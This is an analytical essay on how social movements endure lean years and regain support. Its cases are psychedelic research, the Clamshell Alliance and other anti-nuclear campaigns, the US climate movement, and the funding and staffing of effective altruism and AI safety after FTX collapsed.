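In the 1950s and early 1960s, psychiatrists treated about 40,000 patients with LSD and similar drugs and published more than 1,000 papers on the results. Then recreational use spread, and Sandoz, the Swiss company that made LSD, stopped supplying it. In 1970 Congress put the drugs in the most restrictive legal category, for substances with no accepted medical use. Scientists could still apply for permission to study them, but few did, and hardly anyone would fund the research. One of the last American programmes, in Maryland, ended around 1977.

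The ban may not have started the decline. The historian Matthew Oram argues that LSD therapy was already in difficulty because of a 1962 law requiring drug makers to prove their products effective. Proof meant comparing patients who got the drug with patients who didn't, without the patients knowing which group they were in. That was hard to do with LSD because people who have taken a large dose can usually tell.

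Private organizations kept psychedelic research going. Rick Doblin founded the Multidisciplinary Association for Psychedelic Studies (MAPS) in 1986, after the American government banned MDMA, a drug that some therapists had been using. Scientists set up the Heffter Research Institute in 1993, and Amanda Feilding founded what became the Beckley Foundation in Britain in 1998. These organizations raised money, helped researchers write applications and kept older therapists in touch with younger ones. Other therapists kept practicing illegally, which preserved their skills but produced no data that a regulator could use.

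Human research on psychedelics resumed in 1990, when Rick Strassman at the University of New Mexico began giving DMT to volunteers. The study that did the most for the field's standing came from Johns Hopkins University in 2006. Roland Griffiths gave psilocybin, the active ingredient of magic mushrooms, to 36 healthy volunteers under controlled conditions, and many of them rated it among the most meaningful experiences of their lives. Private donors who had waited for years helped pay for the study. Griffiths made it credible because he came from outside the field. He had built his reputation studying addictive drugs, so critics couldn't easily dismiss him as a leftover from the 1960s.

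MAPS meanwhile raised more than $100 million, largely in donations, to get MDMA approved as a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder. In the second of its two decisive trials, 71% of patients who had therapy with MDMA no longer met the criteria for the disorder, compared with 48% of those who had therapy with a placebo. Lykos Therapeutics, a company MAPS had created, applied for approval. In June 2024, FDA advisers voted 9 to 2 that the data did not show the treatment was effective. That August, the FDA refused approval and asked for another large trial.

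The belief that had kept MAPS going for 38 years had become a reason for the FDA's advisers to distrust its results. Critics said that therapists and participants came from a community that already believed in MDMA. About two in five patients had used the drug before the trials, and most could guess whether they had been given it, the same problem that had troubled LSD therapy 60 years before. Therapists in an earlier trial had behaved abusively towards a patient. The day after the FDA's refusal, a journal retracted three papers on MDMA therapy. Lykos dismissed about three-quarters of its staff, and Doblin left its board.

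The damage to the rest of the field seems smaller. By 2024 universities, companies and the NIH were funding psychedelic research, so the field no longer depended on MAPS. In June 2025 the British company Compass Pathways reported that, in a trial of 258 people, a single dose of psilocybin had reduced depression by 3.6 points more than a placebo on a 60-point scale. The effect was modest, but it came from a team without MAPS's history. New investors rescued Lykos that year. In 2023 Australia had begun allowing authorised psychiatrists to prescribe MDMA and psilocybin. At the start of 2026 the FDA had approved neither drug, but several companies were running large trials of psilocybin and LSD.

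### What helps a group last and what helps it grow

Taylor's properties mostly work by reducing the share of members who leave. If a group recruits nobody and loses a share a of its active members each year, the time it takes to shrink from N members to M is

t = ln(N/M) / −ln(1 − a)

For a group that begins with 200 active members, as the National Woman's Party had in 1952, this gives the following.

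| Members lost each year | Years until only 20 remain | Recruits needed each year to stay at 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 10 |
| 10% | 22 | 20 |
| 20% | 10 | 40 |

The quiet period for nuclear campaigners after 1963 lasted about 17 years, and the one for psychedelic research lasted nearly 30. A group that took in no recruits and lost 10% of its members a year could have survived 17 years but not 30. If the party had kept losing 20% a year, as it was around 1950, it would have had about eight active members by 1966, so its losses must have slowed or it must have found some recruits.

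A closed group can lose few members because they know and agree with one another. But being closed also keeps recruitment low, and the remaining members get older. The study *Political Generations, Micro-Cohorts, and the Transformation of Social Movements* proposes that people who join a movement together keep much of their shared identity for years, and that the movement changes as new cohorts replace them. A group without newcomers is therefore likely to preserve its founders' ideas, including those that put younger people off.

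Centralisation involves a similar conflict. Simiti's review finds that strict hierarchies usually weaken commitment, because members have little say and form fewer friendships. This seems to contradict Taylor, but the review also notes that the best form of organisation depends on whether a movement is rising or falling. Two hundred people who have all accepted Alice Paul's authority can work efficiently under it, though several thousand new members probably wouldn't accept it.

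A surviving group could change its rules when support returns, but few seem to manage it. In two of three Swedish movements, the average local group hardly grew after its founding, according to records of 29,193 groups across all three between 1881 and 1940. CND did grow enormously, so such growth is possible. More often, new members join a new organisation, as they did with NOW and the American freeze campaign, and the surviving group supplies experienced people, a finished policy proposal or a building. Judging a surviving group by whether it regains its old size would miss most of its value.

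The party members who wanted to recruit widely in 1947 may have been about 20 years early, though nobody could have known then when the political climate would change. If Paul had given way, new members might have left within a year or two, or replaced the amendment with a more popular goal. A less risky policy is to keep control of the goals in a small core while admitting younger people to meetings, training and junior posts, so that the group has some members under 40 when an opportunity comes.

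Some traits help a group both when support is low and when it returns. Low fixed costs let it last longer without preventing it from hiring later. Good records save new members from repeating old work. Members with jobs in unions, universities or government can support themselves while the cause is unpopular and later introduce it to colleagues. Independent critics are also useful when support is low, although they make a small group less comfortable. MAPS had plenty of believers but needed more people to warn it, before 2024, of the objections the FDA's advisers would raise.

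## What brings supporters back

A group that has survived years of low support needs new people before it can campaign on a large scale again. Recruits sometimes arrive all at once after a trigger event, such as an accident or a mass arrest, that draws attention to the cause. The group can also look for a fight it is more likely to win, or seek support from people who have never backed it.

### From attention to membership

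Suppose an accident sends 100,000 people to a campaign's website. If 5% sign up, a fifth of those do a first task, half of those go on to training and 40% of the people trained are still active a year later, the campaign gains

100,000 × 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 200 members

Doubling any of these rates doubles the gain. But if the group can train only 100 people before interest fades, it gains 40 members, even with ten times the publicity.

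The time available is short, since a peak usually lasts two to four months, according to an article in Stanford Social Innovation Review written for donors by a member of the Ayni Institute, an activist training organisation. After white supremacists attacked protesters in Charlottesville in August 2017, one trainer in California got requests from all over the United States and couldn't meet them. IfNotNow, a group of young Jewish activists, did better that year by inviting people from its large protests to one- or two-day trainings, where they formed small teams.

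The article recommends that donors pay for such training and names the institute as a possible recipient. It doesn't compare groups that trained their newcomers with groups that didn't, so the advice is plausible but untested. It also cites research finding that campaigns almost always succeed if they keep 3.5% of the population involved for three months. That research mostly concerns attempts to overthrow governments, so 3.5% is a poor target for a group that wants a new regulation.

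### Kingdon's and Birkland's accounts

A new policy needs more than public attention. In 1984 the American political scientist John Kingdon argued that policy changes when three separate "streams" meet, and he called the brief period when they do a policy window. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes the problem stream as the recognition that something needs fixing, the policy stream as the development of workable proposals, and the politics stream as elections, lobbying and the public mood. A disaster can make a problem urgent overnight, but drafting a good bill takes months, so campaigners need one ready.

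Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, studied the disasters themselves. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* describes "focusing events" as sudden, rare and harmful, with effects that vary over time and between fields. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, Birkland (1998) found that most focusing events change which issues dominate debate in their field. They can also mobilise interest groups, some trying to widen the debate and others to contain it. Earthquakes have no lobby, but after a reactor accident the industry and its opponents both start campaigning at once.

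### Growth and despair at Seabrook

In the summer of 1976, federal regulators approved two reactors at Seabrook, on the coast of New Hampshire. Opponents had failed to stop the project in licensing hearings, and the state had ignored several towns that voted against it. The opponents formed the Clamshell Alliance to occupy the site without violence.

The Clamshell Alliance wanted each occupation to be ten times the size of the last. Its history, *Taking Direct Action*, reports that police arrested 18 people on 1 August 1976, about 180 three weeks later and 1,415 at the occupation that began on 30 April 1977. Thirteen days after that occupation began, the state released the more than 500 people still in custody. News coverage of the arrests led people elsewhere to start similar alliances. The Alliance's next target was 18,000 occupiers in June 1978. Two more tenfold increases would have required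 1.8 million people, about twice the population of New Hampshire.

In February 1978 the activist trainer Bill Moyer went to speak to 45 Clamshell organisers. He expected them to be proud, but they were dejected because the plant was still being built. He spent most of the night drafting a scheme to persuade them that they were succeeding.

*The Movement Action Plan* (Moyer, 1987) sets out the finished version, which has eight stages. In the first three, a problem goes largely unnoticed, its opponents show that official channels don't work, and discontent grows. In the fourth, "take-off", a trigger event and a wave of protest make the problem a public issue. In the fifth, which comes within a year or two, many activists decide they have failed, because they are exhausted and had expected a quick victory. This stage overlaps with the sixth, in which the movement slowly wins over the majority.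 In the last two, the movement succeeds and then defends what it has won.

The evidence for this scheme is thin. Moyer claimed that every major movement of the previous 20 years had gone through such a collapse soon after take-off, but he gave examples rather than a systematic count. He called the scheme "only a theoretical model", built it from movements he considered successful, and intended it partly to encourage tired people. Nobody appears to have tested it independently.

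Mark and Paul Engler, in openDemocracy's *Surviving the ups and downs of social movements*, write that trainees often recognised their own experience in the scheme. That suggests despair is common, but not that success follows it. If 90% of the movements that later win and 90% of those that later lose go through despair, a group learns nothing about its prospects from being in it. The Englers warn against reading the scheme as a guarantee. They prefer another part of it, where the test of a movement is whether public support is rising, which pollsters can at least measure.

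The nuclear case is also a weaker example than Moyer made it seem. By his own figures, utilities ordered only six reactors and cancelled more than 20 in 1975 and 1976, before the Seabrook arrests that he says launched the movement. The arrests can't have started the decline, though local opponents had been active for years and may have contributed to it. But in the Boston Globe's *Legacy of Seabrook nuclear protest debated* (2017), a historian at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission gives the movement a good deal of the credit for stopping the expansion of nuclear power. High costs, inflation and slower economic growth also hurt the industry.

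### The split of 1978

By 1978 the utility had put tall fences around the site. Some members wanted to cut them, while others thought this would provoke the police and lose local support. The Alliance made decisions by consensus, which had worked while members agreed.

New Hampshire's attorney general, Tom Rath, knew about the dispute. A few weeks before the June occupation, he got the state to offer a legal rally on the site instead. Neighbours who had promised camping grounds began to withdraw, and the Alliance's coordinating committee accepted the offer without asking all the local groups. About 20,000 people came, making the rally the Alliance's largest event at Seabrook, but many members felt that the committee had broken the rules that held the organisation together.

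Those who were most disappointed formed the Coalition for Direct Action at Seabrook. About 2,000 people joined its attempt to occupy the site in October 1979, and police drove them off with tear gas and fire hoses. About 1,500 joined the next attempt, in May 1980, according to Shipp's *New Hampshire thwarts occupation of nuclear site* in The Christian Science Monitor. The more militant tactics did not restore the growth of 1977.

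### What Three Mile Island restored

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Arnie Alpert, who worked in the Clamshell office, recalls in Waging Nonviolence's *45 years after Three Mile Island, we need a ‘No Nukes’ comeback* (2024) that activists and journalists called from around the world. A national news agency quoted him opposite Edward Teller, the physicist known as the father of the hydrogen bomb. The company responsible for the valve that had malfunctioned paid for pro-nuclear advertisements featuring Teller, a clear case of a business trying to contain a focusing event.

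Mass protest returned within six weeks of the accident. More than 50,000 people attended a rally in Washington on 6 May, and some estimates were as high as 120,000 (Global Nonviolent Action Database, *Clamshell Alliance campaigns against Seabrook Nuclear Power Plant, New Hampshire, 1976-1989*). In October police arrested more than 1,000 people blocking the New York Stock Exchange. Piazza and Perretti (2019), in *Firm Behavior and the Evolution of Activism*, found 341 anti-nuclear protests reported in The New York Times between 1960 and 1995, with a peak at the time of the accident.

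Organisers could move this fast because the alliances formed after 1977 already had contacts and trained people. The sociologist Edward Walsh, who studied the accident, thought groups form more easily where people already have an organised set of protest ideas to draw on (cited in Argonne National Laboratory's *Emergence of Interest Groups*, 1985). People living near the plant formed new groups too. *Differential Paths to Political Activism* (Cable, Walsh and Warland, 1988) compared four of them and found two separate routes into protest.

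The accident helped the Clamshell Alliance much less. By the Alliance's own account, it never regained the numbers or credibility it had in 1977. Its members already agreed that reactors were dangerous, so an accident could not settle their quarrel over cutting fences and who had the right to make the group's decisions. The new supporters also had other groups to join.

Most of the crowd didn't stay. The Global Nonviolent Action Database records no large anti-nuclear protests between 1981 and 1986, and many activists moved to the campaign for a nuclear weapons freeze. In *To fukushima with love*, Angelique and Culley studied 31 people who had stayed active around Three Mile Island for three decades. They found that anger, a sense of moral duty and the support of others helped sustain these activists, though people who dropped out may have had the same motives and support.

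Public alarm also faded. In 2024 the House of Representatives voted 365 to 36 for a bill to help the nuclear industry. Later that year the owner of Three Mile Island's undamaged reactor announced plans to restart it and supply power to Microsoft.

### Chernobyl in four countries

The far worse accident at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986 let researchers compare prepared and unprepared movements. In *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue*, Koopmans and Duyvendak counted the protests reported in one national newspaper in each of four countries.

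| Country | State of the movement before the accident | Protest afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| West Germany | In the middle of a campaign against a reprocessing plant at Wackersdorf, with support from the main opposition party | Sharp rise, including mass demonstrations and sabotage |
| Switzerland | Less active than in Germany | Moderate rise, in a few large demonstrations |
| France | Marginal since 1981, with every major party in favour of nuclear power | Slightly more events, but hardly more participants |
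| Netherlands | Largely inactive after a failed campaign in 1981 | No change; a few dozen people at the few rallies held |

The Dutch government also postponed its decision on new reactors just before an election, so protesters had no immediate decision to oppose. Koopmans and Duyvendak conclude that political openings and earlier mobilisation mattered far more than the event.

Fallout is a rival explanation, since Germany and Switzerland received more radiation on average than France and the Netherlands and also had more protest. Koopmans and Duyvendak answer that exposure varied enormously within each country, that nobody could measure it reliably in the first weeks, and that Germans demonstrated in areas with little contamination. Their answer is fairly convincing for the immediate reaction. But German protest had been rising since 1985, so part of the increase might have happened without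 the accident.

### Following the money at Seabrook

Opponents of Seabrook made more progress when they stopped relying on occupations. The utility was charging customers for a plant that did not yet produce electricity. Jeff Brummer, one of the Alliance's founders, helped make these charges the main issue in the 1978 governor's election. The challenger won, and the state banned the charges. The utility later went bankrupt, and the owners abandoned one of the plant's two reactors after spending $900 million on it.

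Opponents then gained when Governor Michael Dukakis of Massachusetts, which borders New Hampshire, refused in 1986 to submit an evacuation plan. His refusal helped delay the finished reactor, which opened in 1990 at more than six times its original price. The campaign failed to stop the plant but made other companies more wary of building one.

Political scientists call this a change of venue. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, who developed the idea in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), used nuclear power as a leading example. For years a few officials and members of Congress friendly to the industry controlled nuclear policy, until opponents took the issue to courts, state governments and other committees. A new venue helps if the people in charge there have different interests. New Hampshire's voters, for example, could object to a higher electricity bill without understanding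 reactor safety.

Smaller victories can also keep people involved. Piazza and Perretti found that local anti-nuclear protest increased after a company cancelled a reactor. After a company completed one, anti-nuclear protest declined and protest on other causes increased. The link isn't necessarily causal, since companies may have cancelled reactors where opposition was already growing. But it suggests that a group looking for a new target should choose one it can beat.

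### The climate movement after 2010

American climate campaigners suffered two defeats in eight months. In December 2009, the United Nations summit in Copenhagen ended with voluntary pledges instead of a binding treaty. In July 2010, Senate leaders gave up on a cap-and-trade bill, which would have set a falling limit on emissions and let companies trade emission permits. The House had passed its version 219 to 212.

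Theda Skocpol, a political scientist at Harvard, published the best-known diagnosis of the cap-and-trade bill's failure in January 2013. She argued that the large environmental groups had bargained with corporations in Washington because they believed business support would bring Republican votes. But Republican activists and voters had been turning against climate policy since about 2007, and the environmental groups had no national network of ordinary members to counter them. Supporters of health care reform had built such a network, and their bill passed in March 2010. Skocpol recommended selling the carbon permits and dividing the proceeds among all citizens, which would give the public a reason to defend the law.

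Joseph Romm, a climate writer and former energy official, replied that she had let President Obama off too lightly for not fighting for the bill. Other critics pointed to the recession and the 60 votes the bill needed in the Senate. The 60-vote requirement is a strong objection, since even a large movement might not have won over senators from coal states. Later events also gave her proposed remedy little support. In 2016, Washington state voters rejected a carbon tax that would have returned the money mainly through lower sales taxes. Some environmental and social justice groups opposed it because they wanted the money spent on clean energy and poorer communities.

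Campaigners had begun to change targets before Skocpol wrote. In November 2010, less than four months after the Senate gave up, Californians voted by about 62% to 38% to keep their state's climate law. The Sierra Club, a conservation group, fought coal plants one at a time before state regulators, helped from 2011 by $50 million from Michael Bloomberg. By its count, more than 300 of about 530 American coal plants had closed or set a closing date by 2020. Cheap natural gas was probably a major cause.

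The best-known new target was Keystone XL, a pipeline planned to carry oil from Canada's tar sands. It needed a presidential permit because it would cross the border, so campaigners had to persuade the president rather than 60 senators. In August and September 2011, police arrested more than 1,200 people outside the White House at protests led by the writer Bill McKibben and his group, 350.org. Obama rejected the pipeline in 2015, Donald Trump revived it in 2017 and Joe Biden cancelled it in 2021. The campaign trained many activists, but stopping one pipeline had a small effect on emissions. A State Department review in 2014 had concluded that companies would probably extract the oil anyway.

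Other groups tried to widen the movement. The Sunrise Movement, which young activists launched in 2017, occupied Nancy Pelosi's office in November 2018 to demand a Green New Deal. The resolution that followed combined climate policy with jobs, health care and housing. The combination attracted people who cared more about wages than carbon, but it also made the plan easier for Republicans to reject as a whole.

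### The 2022 law and its partial repeal

The Inflation Reduction Act became law in August 2022, 12 years after the cap-and-trade bill failed. Congress's budget office expected it to provide roughly $370 billion for energy and climate over ten years. It relied on subsidies and set no national limit on emissions. It also required the government to keep offering land for oil and gas drilling, a concession made to win the vote of Senator Joe Manchin of West Virginia.

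The movement had helped make climate a priority for Democrats, but the law's passage does not show that Skocpol was right about mass support. Democrats passed it with a budget procedure that needed 50 senators and the vice president instead of 60 senators. The final deal came from private talks between Manchin and the Senate's Democratic leader, the kind of insider bargaining Skocpol had criticised.

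Later events fit her argument better. In July 2025 Republicans passed a tax law that ended the credits for electric cars that September and those for household solar panels at the end of the year. It also phased out support for new wind and solar farms earlier than planned, but kept credits for nuclear power and batteries. The year before, 18 House Republicans had asked their leaders to protect the credits because of investment in their districts. Most of those still in the House voted for the law. Companies had received much of the money, and few voters seem to have thought of the credits as their own.

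The movement entered 2026 with weaker national organisations. After a sharp fall in income, 350.org announced in late 2025 that it would suspend its American programmes. The New York Times reported that the Sierra Club had lost about 60% of the four million members and supporters it counted in 2019, and linked part of the loss to fights over its wider social justice agenda. Some decline was likely anyway, since opposition to Trump had raised the 2019 figure. In February 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency withdrew the scientific finding on which federal limits on greenhouse gases depended.

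The movement had lost most of its federal gains for the time being, but states that had acted on their own still had working laws. Washington's legislature passed a cap on emissions in 2021, and voters decided by a wide margin in 2024 to keep it. In September 2025, California extended its carbon market to 2045.

### Three ways back compared

| Way back | How fast it worked | Effect on the movement's aims |
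|---|---|---|
| Waiting for an event | Less than six weeks from Three Mile Island to a mass rally, but seven years until the next comparable accident | Old aims survive, with more weight on whatever the event exposed |
| Changing the target or level of government | Under four months to the California vote; 13 months to the Keystone arrests | Aims become narrower, more local or both |
| Widening the membership | More than eight years from the Senate defeat to the Green New Deal resolution | Aims multiply, and new allies expect a say in them |

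Waiting for a disaster gives a group the least control. It can prepare a bill and a training course, but it can't control when an accident happens, and a group that needs a disaster has to explain why it couldn't prevent one. The German case suggests that campaigners do better if they are already active when the event comes. A winnable local campaign can keep them active, so changing the target is the most practical first step after a defeat. AI risk advocates have done this by taking bills to California.

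A group risks treating the substitute target as its goal. A climate group can spend ten years fighting a pipeline and have little to offer when Congress is ready to write a national law. A good substitute target also weakens the opponent on the larger issue. Nuclear opponents partly avoided the problem because utilities also used the charges on electricity bills to pay for other reactors.

Widening the membership takes longest and causes the most trouble inside the organisation, as the Sierra Club found. But it may be the only one of the three that protects a law after the party that passed it loses power, if the new members include some of that party's opponents. The Green New Deal mostly united groups that already leaned towards the Democrats, which helped pass a law in 2022 but did little to protect it in 2025, when Republicans controlled Congress.

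## AI safety work after the collapse of FTX

AI safety lost its second-largest donor when FTX collapsed in November 2022. ChatGPT came out 19 days later and brought the field more public attention than it had ever had. By 2025, AI safety had nearly three times as many staff as in 2022. Effective altruism, the movement that had supplied much of AI safety's money and many of its people, shrank for two years before it grew again. Both had lost the same donor, so something else must explain why they fared so differently.

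### FTX and its Future Fund

FTX was an exchange where customers traded cryptocurrencies for ordinary money. Sam Bankman-Fried co-founded it in 2019, and investors later valued it at $32 billion. He was the best-known donor in effective altruism. As *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI* recounts, a news report in November 2022 pointed to a possible conflict of interest between FTX and a trading firm he also owned. Customers tried to withdraw their money, but FTX had already spent, invested or given away much of it. The company filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later.

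His foundation had opened the Future Fund that February to pay for projects that might improve humanity's long-term prospects. EA Forum's *Future Fund* records that the fund planned to give away at least $100 million, and perhaps as much as $1 billion, by the end of the year. *EA Updates for April 2022* (2022) observed that even the lower figure would put its giving on a similar level to Open Philanthropy's. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was by far the movement's largest funder, and spends mainly the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

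The Future Fund spent quickly. By the end of June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. It had given more than 100 "regrantors" budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars each to hand out at their discretion, and they chose 60 of its first 76 AI grants. The regrantors all depended on the same company, though to a researcher looking for money they must have looked like a hundred new funders. Almost half of the fund's grants were for less than $50,000, so many recipients were probably individuals or tiny projects with no reserves.

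### How much AI safety lost

The total quoted in newspapers was far too high. The New York Times reported that FTX had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI-related organisations, but $500 million of that was an investment in Anthropic, an AI company whose founders wanted to make safer language models. When a shareholder goes bankrupt, the company keeps the money it got for the shares, and the shareholder's creditors get the shares. According to Sherwood News' *FTX bankruptcy lucrative for hedge funds*, FTX's administrators sold two-thirds of its 8% stake in Anthropic for $884 million. Those shares had cost FTX about $333 million. The profit helped repay creditors 119% of their claims in dollars, although customers who had held bitcoin missed its later rise in price.

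Grants to AI safety were much smaller. The Future Fund reported about $20 million in AI grants by June 2022. Judging by its grants database, the total had reached about $32 million by August, though it may not have paid all of this. Open Philanthropy gave the field about $73 million that year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, funded mostly by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, gave about $7 million, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports many individual researchers, gave about $5 million.

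The Future Fund therefore supplied about 27% of what these four funders gave. Its share of all spending on AI safety was closer to a fifth, since companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI were spending very roughly $30 million a year on their own safety teams. If the other three funders had kept giving at the same rate, the loss of the Future Fund would have raised Open Philanthropy's share of the four funders' money from 62% to 86%.

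The field had also hoped for more money from FTX. About 15% of the Future Fund's money had gone to AI by June. At that rate, a fund that gave away $1 billion a year would have given AI safety $150 million, twice as much as Open Philanthropy did. Counting this money as a loss makes little sense, because FTX was giving away its customers' deposits, but people had made plans that depended on it, and some had presumably left other jobs.

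### Grants that never came and grants that had to go back

The Future Fund team resigned on 10 November, the day before the bankruptcy. Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022) quoted the open letter in which the team warned, with no advance notice to recipients, that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its promised grants.

Organisations that had already received their money faced a different problem, because a bankrupt company's administrators can sometimes reclaim its past gifts for the creditors. According to a court-appointed examiner's later account, reproduced in Open Philanthropy's *FTX Examiner Report*, FTX's lawyers listed more than 1,200 donations and began with the largest. They collected about $70 million from over 50 non-profits without suing anyone, and concluded that the smallest gifts weren't worth the cost of pursuing.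 Many people had nonetheless received demands over grants of less than $50,000.

Effective Ventures probably repaid much more than any other recipient. It was the legal home of several of the movement's central organisations, including the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs the movement's main conferences and online forum. Effective Ventures' *EV updates FTX settlement and the future of EV* reports that its British and American charities repaid $26,786,503, everything they had received from FTX in 2022. If the examiner's $70 million includes this payment, it makes up almost two-fifths of the total.

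The demands continued long after the collapse. In October 2023, FTX asked a court to make the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, disclose records of at least $6.5 million it had received, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023). Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion site LessWrong, said it had received about $4 million and spent nearly all of it before the collapse. It offered a settlement worth a large part of its assets, but FTX's administrators rejected this without a counter-offer. An organisation in that position can't tell how long its reserves will last because it doesn't know how much it will have to hand over.

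Open Philanthropy, the remaining large funder, initially paused most new funding for longtermist work, which aims to benefit the far future and included AI safety. It kept its existing commitments, promised money where a core grantee would otherwise suffer serious disruption, and still considered urgent requests. It also invited applications from people whose Future Fund grants had never arrived and from grantees who wanted to set their grant money aside for FTX's creditors.

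Open Philanthropy's grants that month suggest that the best-known organisations did not wait long for new funding. It gave $5.16 million to the Center for AI Safety and $1.25 million to the Alignment Research Center, which had received exactly the same amount from the Future Fund. The match may be a coincidence, since the dates don't show whether Open Philanthropy decided on either grant before the collapse or after it. A researcher with a $30,000 grant from a regrantor was less likely to be noticed.

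### Two years of decline in effective altruism

By the autumn of 2023, most public measures of effective altruism had stopped rising or were falling. Most of the figures below come from the dashboards of CEA and EA Funds, which pools donations and passes them on as grants.

| Measure | Before the collapse | Ten months or so afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Newsletter subscribers | Up 289 a month on average since June 2020 | Down 153 a month |
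| New pledges to give away a share of income | – | About 70% fewer than in 2022 |
| Monthly donors through EA Funds | Up on the previous year in every month since 2017 | About 20% fewer than a year earlier |
| People logging in to the EA Forum each month | Up 143% in the year to October 2022 | Same as a year earlier |
| Attendance at the London conference | – | Higher than in 2022 |
| 80,000 Hours, a careers advice charity | – | No large change |

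The drop in donors began at once. The number of donors giving through EA Funds had typically risen 36% from November to December, when people give most, but in 2022 it rose 6%. The amount they gave also fell, and by September 2023 it was 23% below the same months of 2022, despite two unusually large monthly totals that September.

These figures somewhat exaggerate the effect of the collapse, because 2022 had been an exceptional year. The Future Fund had put about $34 million into building the movement by June, and the philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* had a large publicity campaign that summer. A return to the levels of late 2021 would have looked like a slump even if nobody had been disillusioned. Growth in the number of donors had also been slowing each year before FTX failed. In early 2023 the movement had further scandals, over sexual misconduct and over an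 old offensive email from a prominent philosopher, and their effects can't be separated from those of FTX in the monthly totals.

The effects of lost money and lost trust are just as hard to tell apart. A newsletter can shrink because disappointed readers unsubscribe or because nobody can pay for the advertisements that used to bring in new ones, and the dashboards showed only the net change. The measures that held up provide some evidence, since a careers charity with secure funding did much better than programmes that relied on ordinary people's goodwill or on outreach budgets, but this is only one charity.

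### What people in the movement said

In December 2022, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with roots in effective altruism, surveyed members of the movement with help from the Centre for Effective Altruism. The collapse of FTX had reduced respondents' satisfaction with the community by between half a point and one point on a ten-point scale. Three in ten said they had substantially lost trust in the community's public figures or leaders, and 38% said they were less likely to associate with effective altruism.

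When Rethink Priorities asked again a year later, average satisfaction had fallen slightly further, from 6.99 to 6.77. Yet respondents remembered being even less satisfied just after the collapse. They may have misremembered, but Rethink Priorities thought it more plausible that morale had kept falling for some months, as details of the fraud came out, and had then partly recovered.

In the second survey, about 39% of respondents also said they had become less involved over the past year, and 29% said they had become more involved. Only 4% had stopped working on all of the movement's projects, but 31% had stopped using the name "EA" while still promoting its ideas or projects. Fewer than 400 people answered, and people who had left in disgust were the least likely to respond, so the true losses were probably larger. Of those who explained their dissatisfaction, 13% called FTX a very important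 reason, fewer than complained about the movement's choice of causes or its leaders in general.

Outsiders had hardly noticed the connection between effective altruism and FTX. In an American poll in early 2023, about 1% of people who had heard of effective altruism mentioned FTX when asked about the movement. Among 233 university students who had heard of it, 13 mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried. Those who knew of the connection thought worse of the movement. The reputational damage was therefore concentrated among insiders and the few journalists, officials and possible recruits who followed the subject closely.

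Some of that damage affected AI safety directly. In 2023, Oliver Habryka, who leads Lightcone, closed the shared offices it ran for AI safety researchers in Berkeley. He said the offices were worth running only if the surrounding community was on course to do good, and that he had come to doubt this, partly because of FTX. The loss of money alone might not have led to the closure.

Effective Ventures tried to answer such doubts with an outside investigation. The law firm Mintz interviewed dozens of people, reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents, and found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures had known of the fraud. The charity did not publish the details, saying that doing so would break confidences and give up legal privileges, so critics had to take the conclusion on trust. The investigation also did not settle whether leaders should have acted on earlier warnings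 about how Bankman-Fried did business, a question that bothered many members more. Effective Ventures tightened its checks on donors and decided to turn its projects into separate organisations, so that a claim against one would no longer threaten the others.

### Growth again in 2025

CEA reports that use of its programmes fell moderately in 2023 and 2024, then grew by 20–25% in 2025, against a target of 7.5–10% (Centre for Effective Altruism, 2026). About 58,000 people took some first step in 2025, such as reading several pages of its website or clicking a link in its newsletter, up from 47,000 in 2024. The newsletter lost subscribers through 2023 and 2024 but had almost 64,000 by the start of 2026. CEA's staff grew from 42 to 66, although 13 of the new people had transferred from Effective Ventures and EA Funds.

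CEA chose these measures, set the targets and reported the results. The growth was very uneven. The number of visitors who viewed at least three pages of its main website rose by about 9,000 after a redesign, and this increase could account for most of the new people at the first level. Attendance at its small local conferences more than doubled because it held nine of them instead of three. The EA Forum, which had not been relaunched, had 1% more logged-in users than the year before. Attendance at the larger conferences rose by 28%, which is better evidence of real interest because CEA says it did not lower its admission standards.

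Whether this was a recovery depends on what "moderate" meant. Suppose a programme lost 10% of its users in each of the two bad years and gained 22.5% in 2025. It would have finished at

0.9 × 0.9 × 1.225 = 99%

of its size in 2022, which is a recovery to level after three years. If it would otherwise have grown by 10% a year, it was still about a quarter below trend. For 2026, CEA set itself a target of 10–15%. It also prepared for a Netflix series about FTX that it expected that year.

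Some effects lasted longer than the fall in numbers. CEA wanted to grow its communications team from one person to seven during 2025 but ended the year with three. It said the movement's damaged reputation made some candidates nervous.

### Nearly three times as many people in AI safety

| | FTEs in 2022 | FTEs in 2025 | Average growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research | 300 | 600 | 26% |
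| Policy, governance and advocacy | 100 | 500 | 71% |
| Total | 400 | 1,100 | 40% |

These estimates come from listing every organisation known to work on AI safety, then visiting each one's website and guessing how many people there work on the subject. The 2025 list was compiled using web searches and an AI research tool, and had 70 technical organisations and 45 others.

The list undercounts some organisations and overcounts others. It gives one Berkeley research group 10 technical staff, but a member put the number at about 18. It gives a Cambridge centre 25 staff, but a researcher there thought that perhaps a quarter of the centre's work was relevant. The list also includes one organisation twice, with 10 people and then with 40, and leaves out many Chinese groups, as well as academics who don't call their work AI safety.

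The growth was probably real, but its size is doubtful. About 440 of the 1,100 people worked for organisations founded in 2023 or later. That leaves some 670 at older organisations, compared with 400 in the earlier count. Either the older organisations had grown by two-thirds despite FTX's collapse, or the first count left out people whom the second included.

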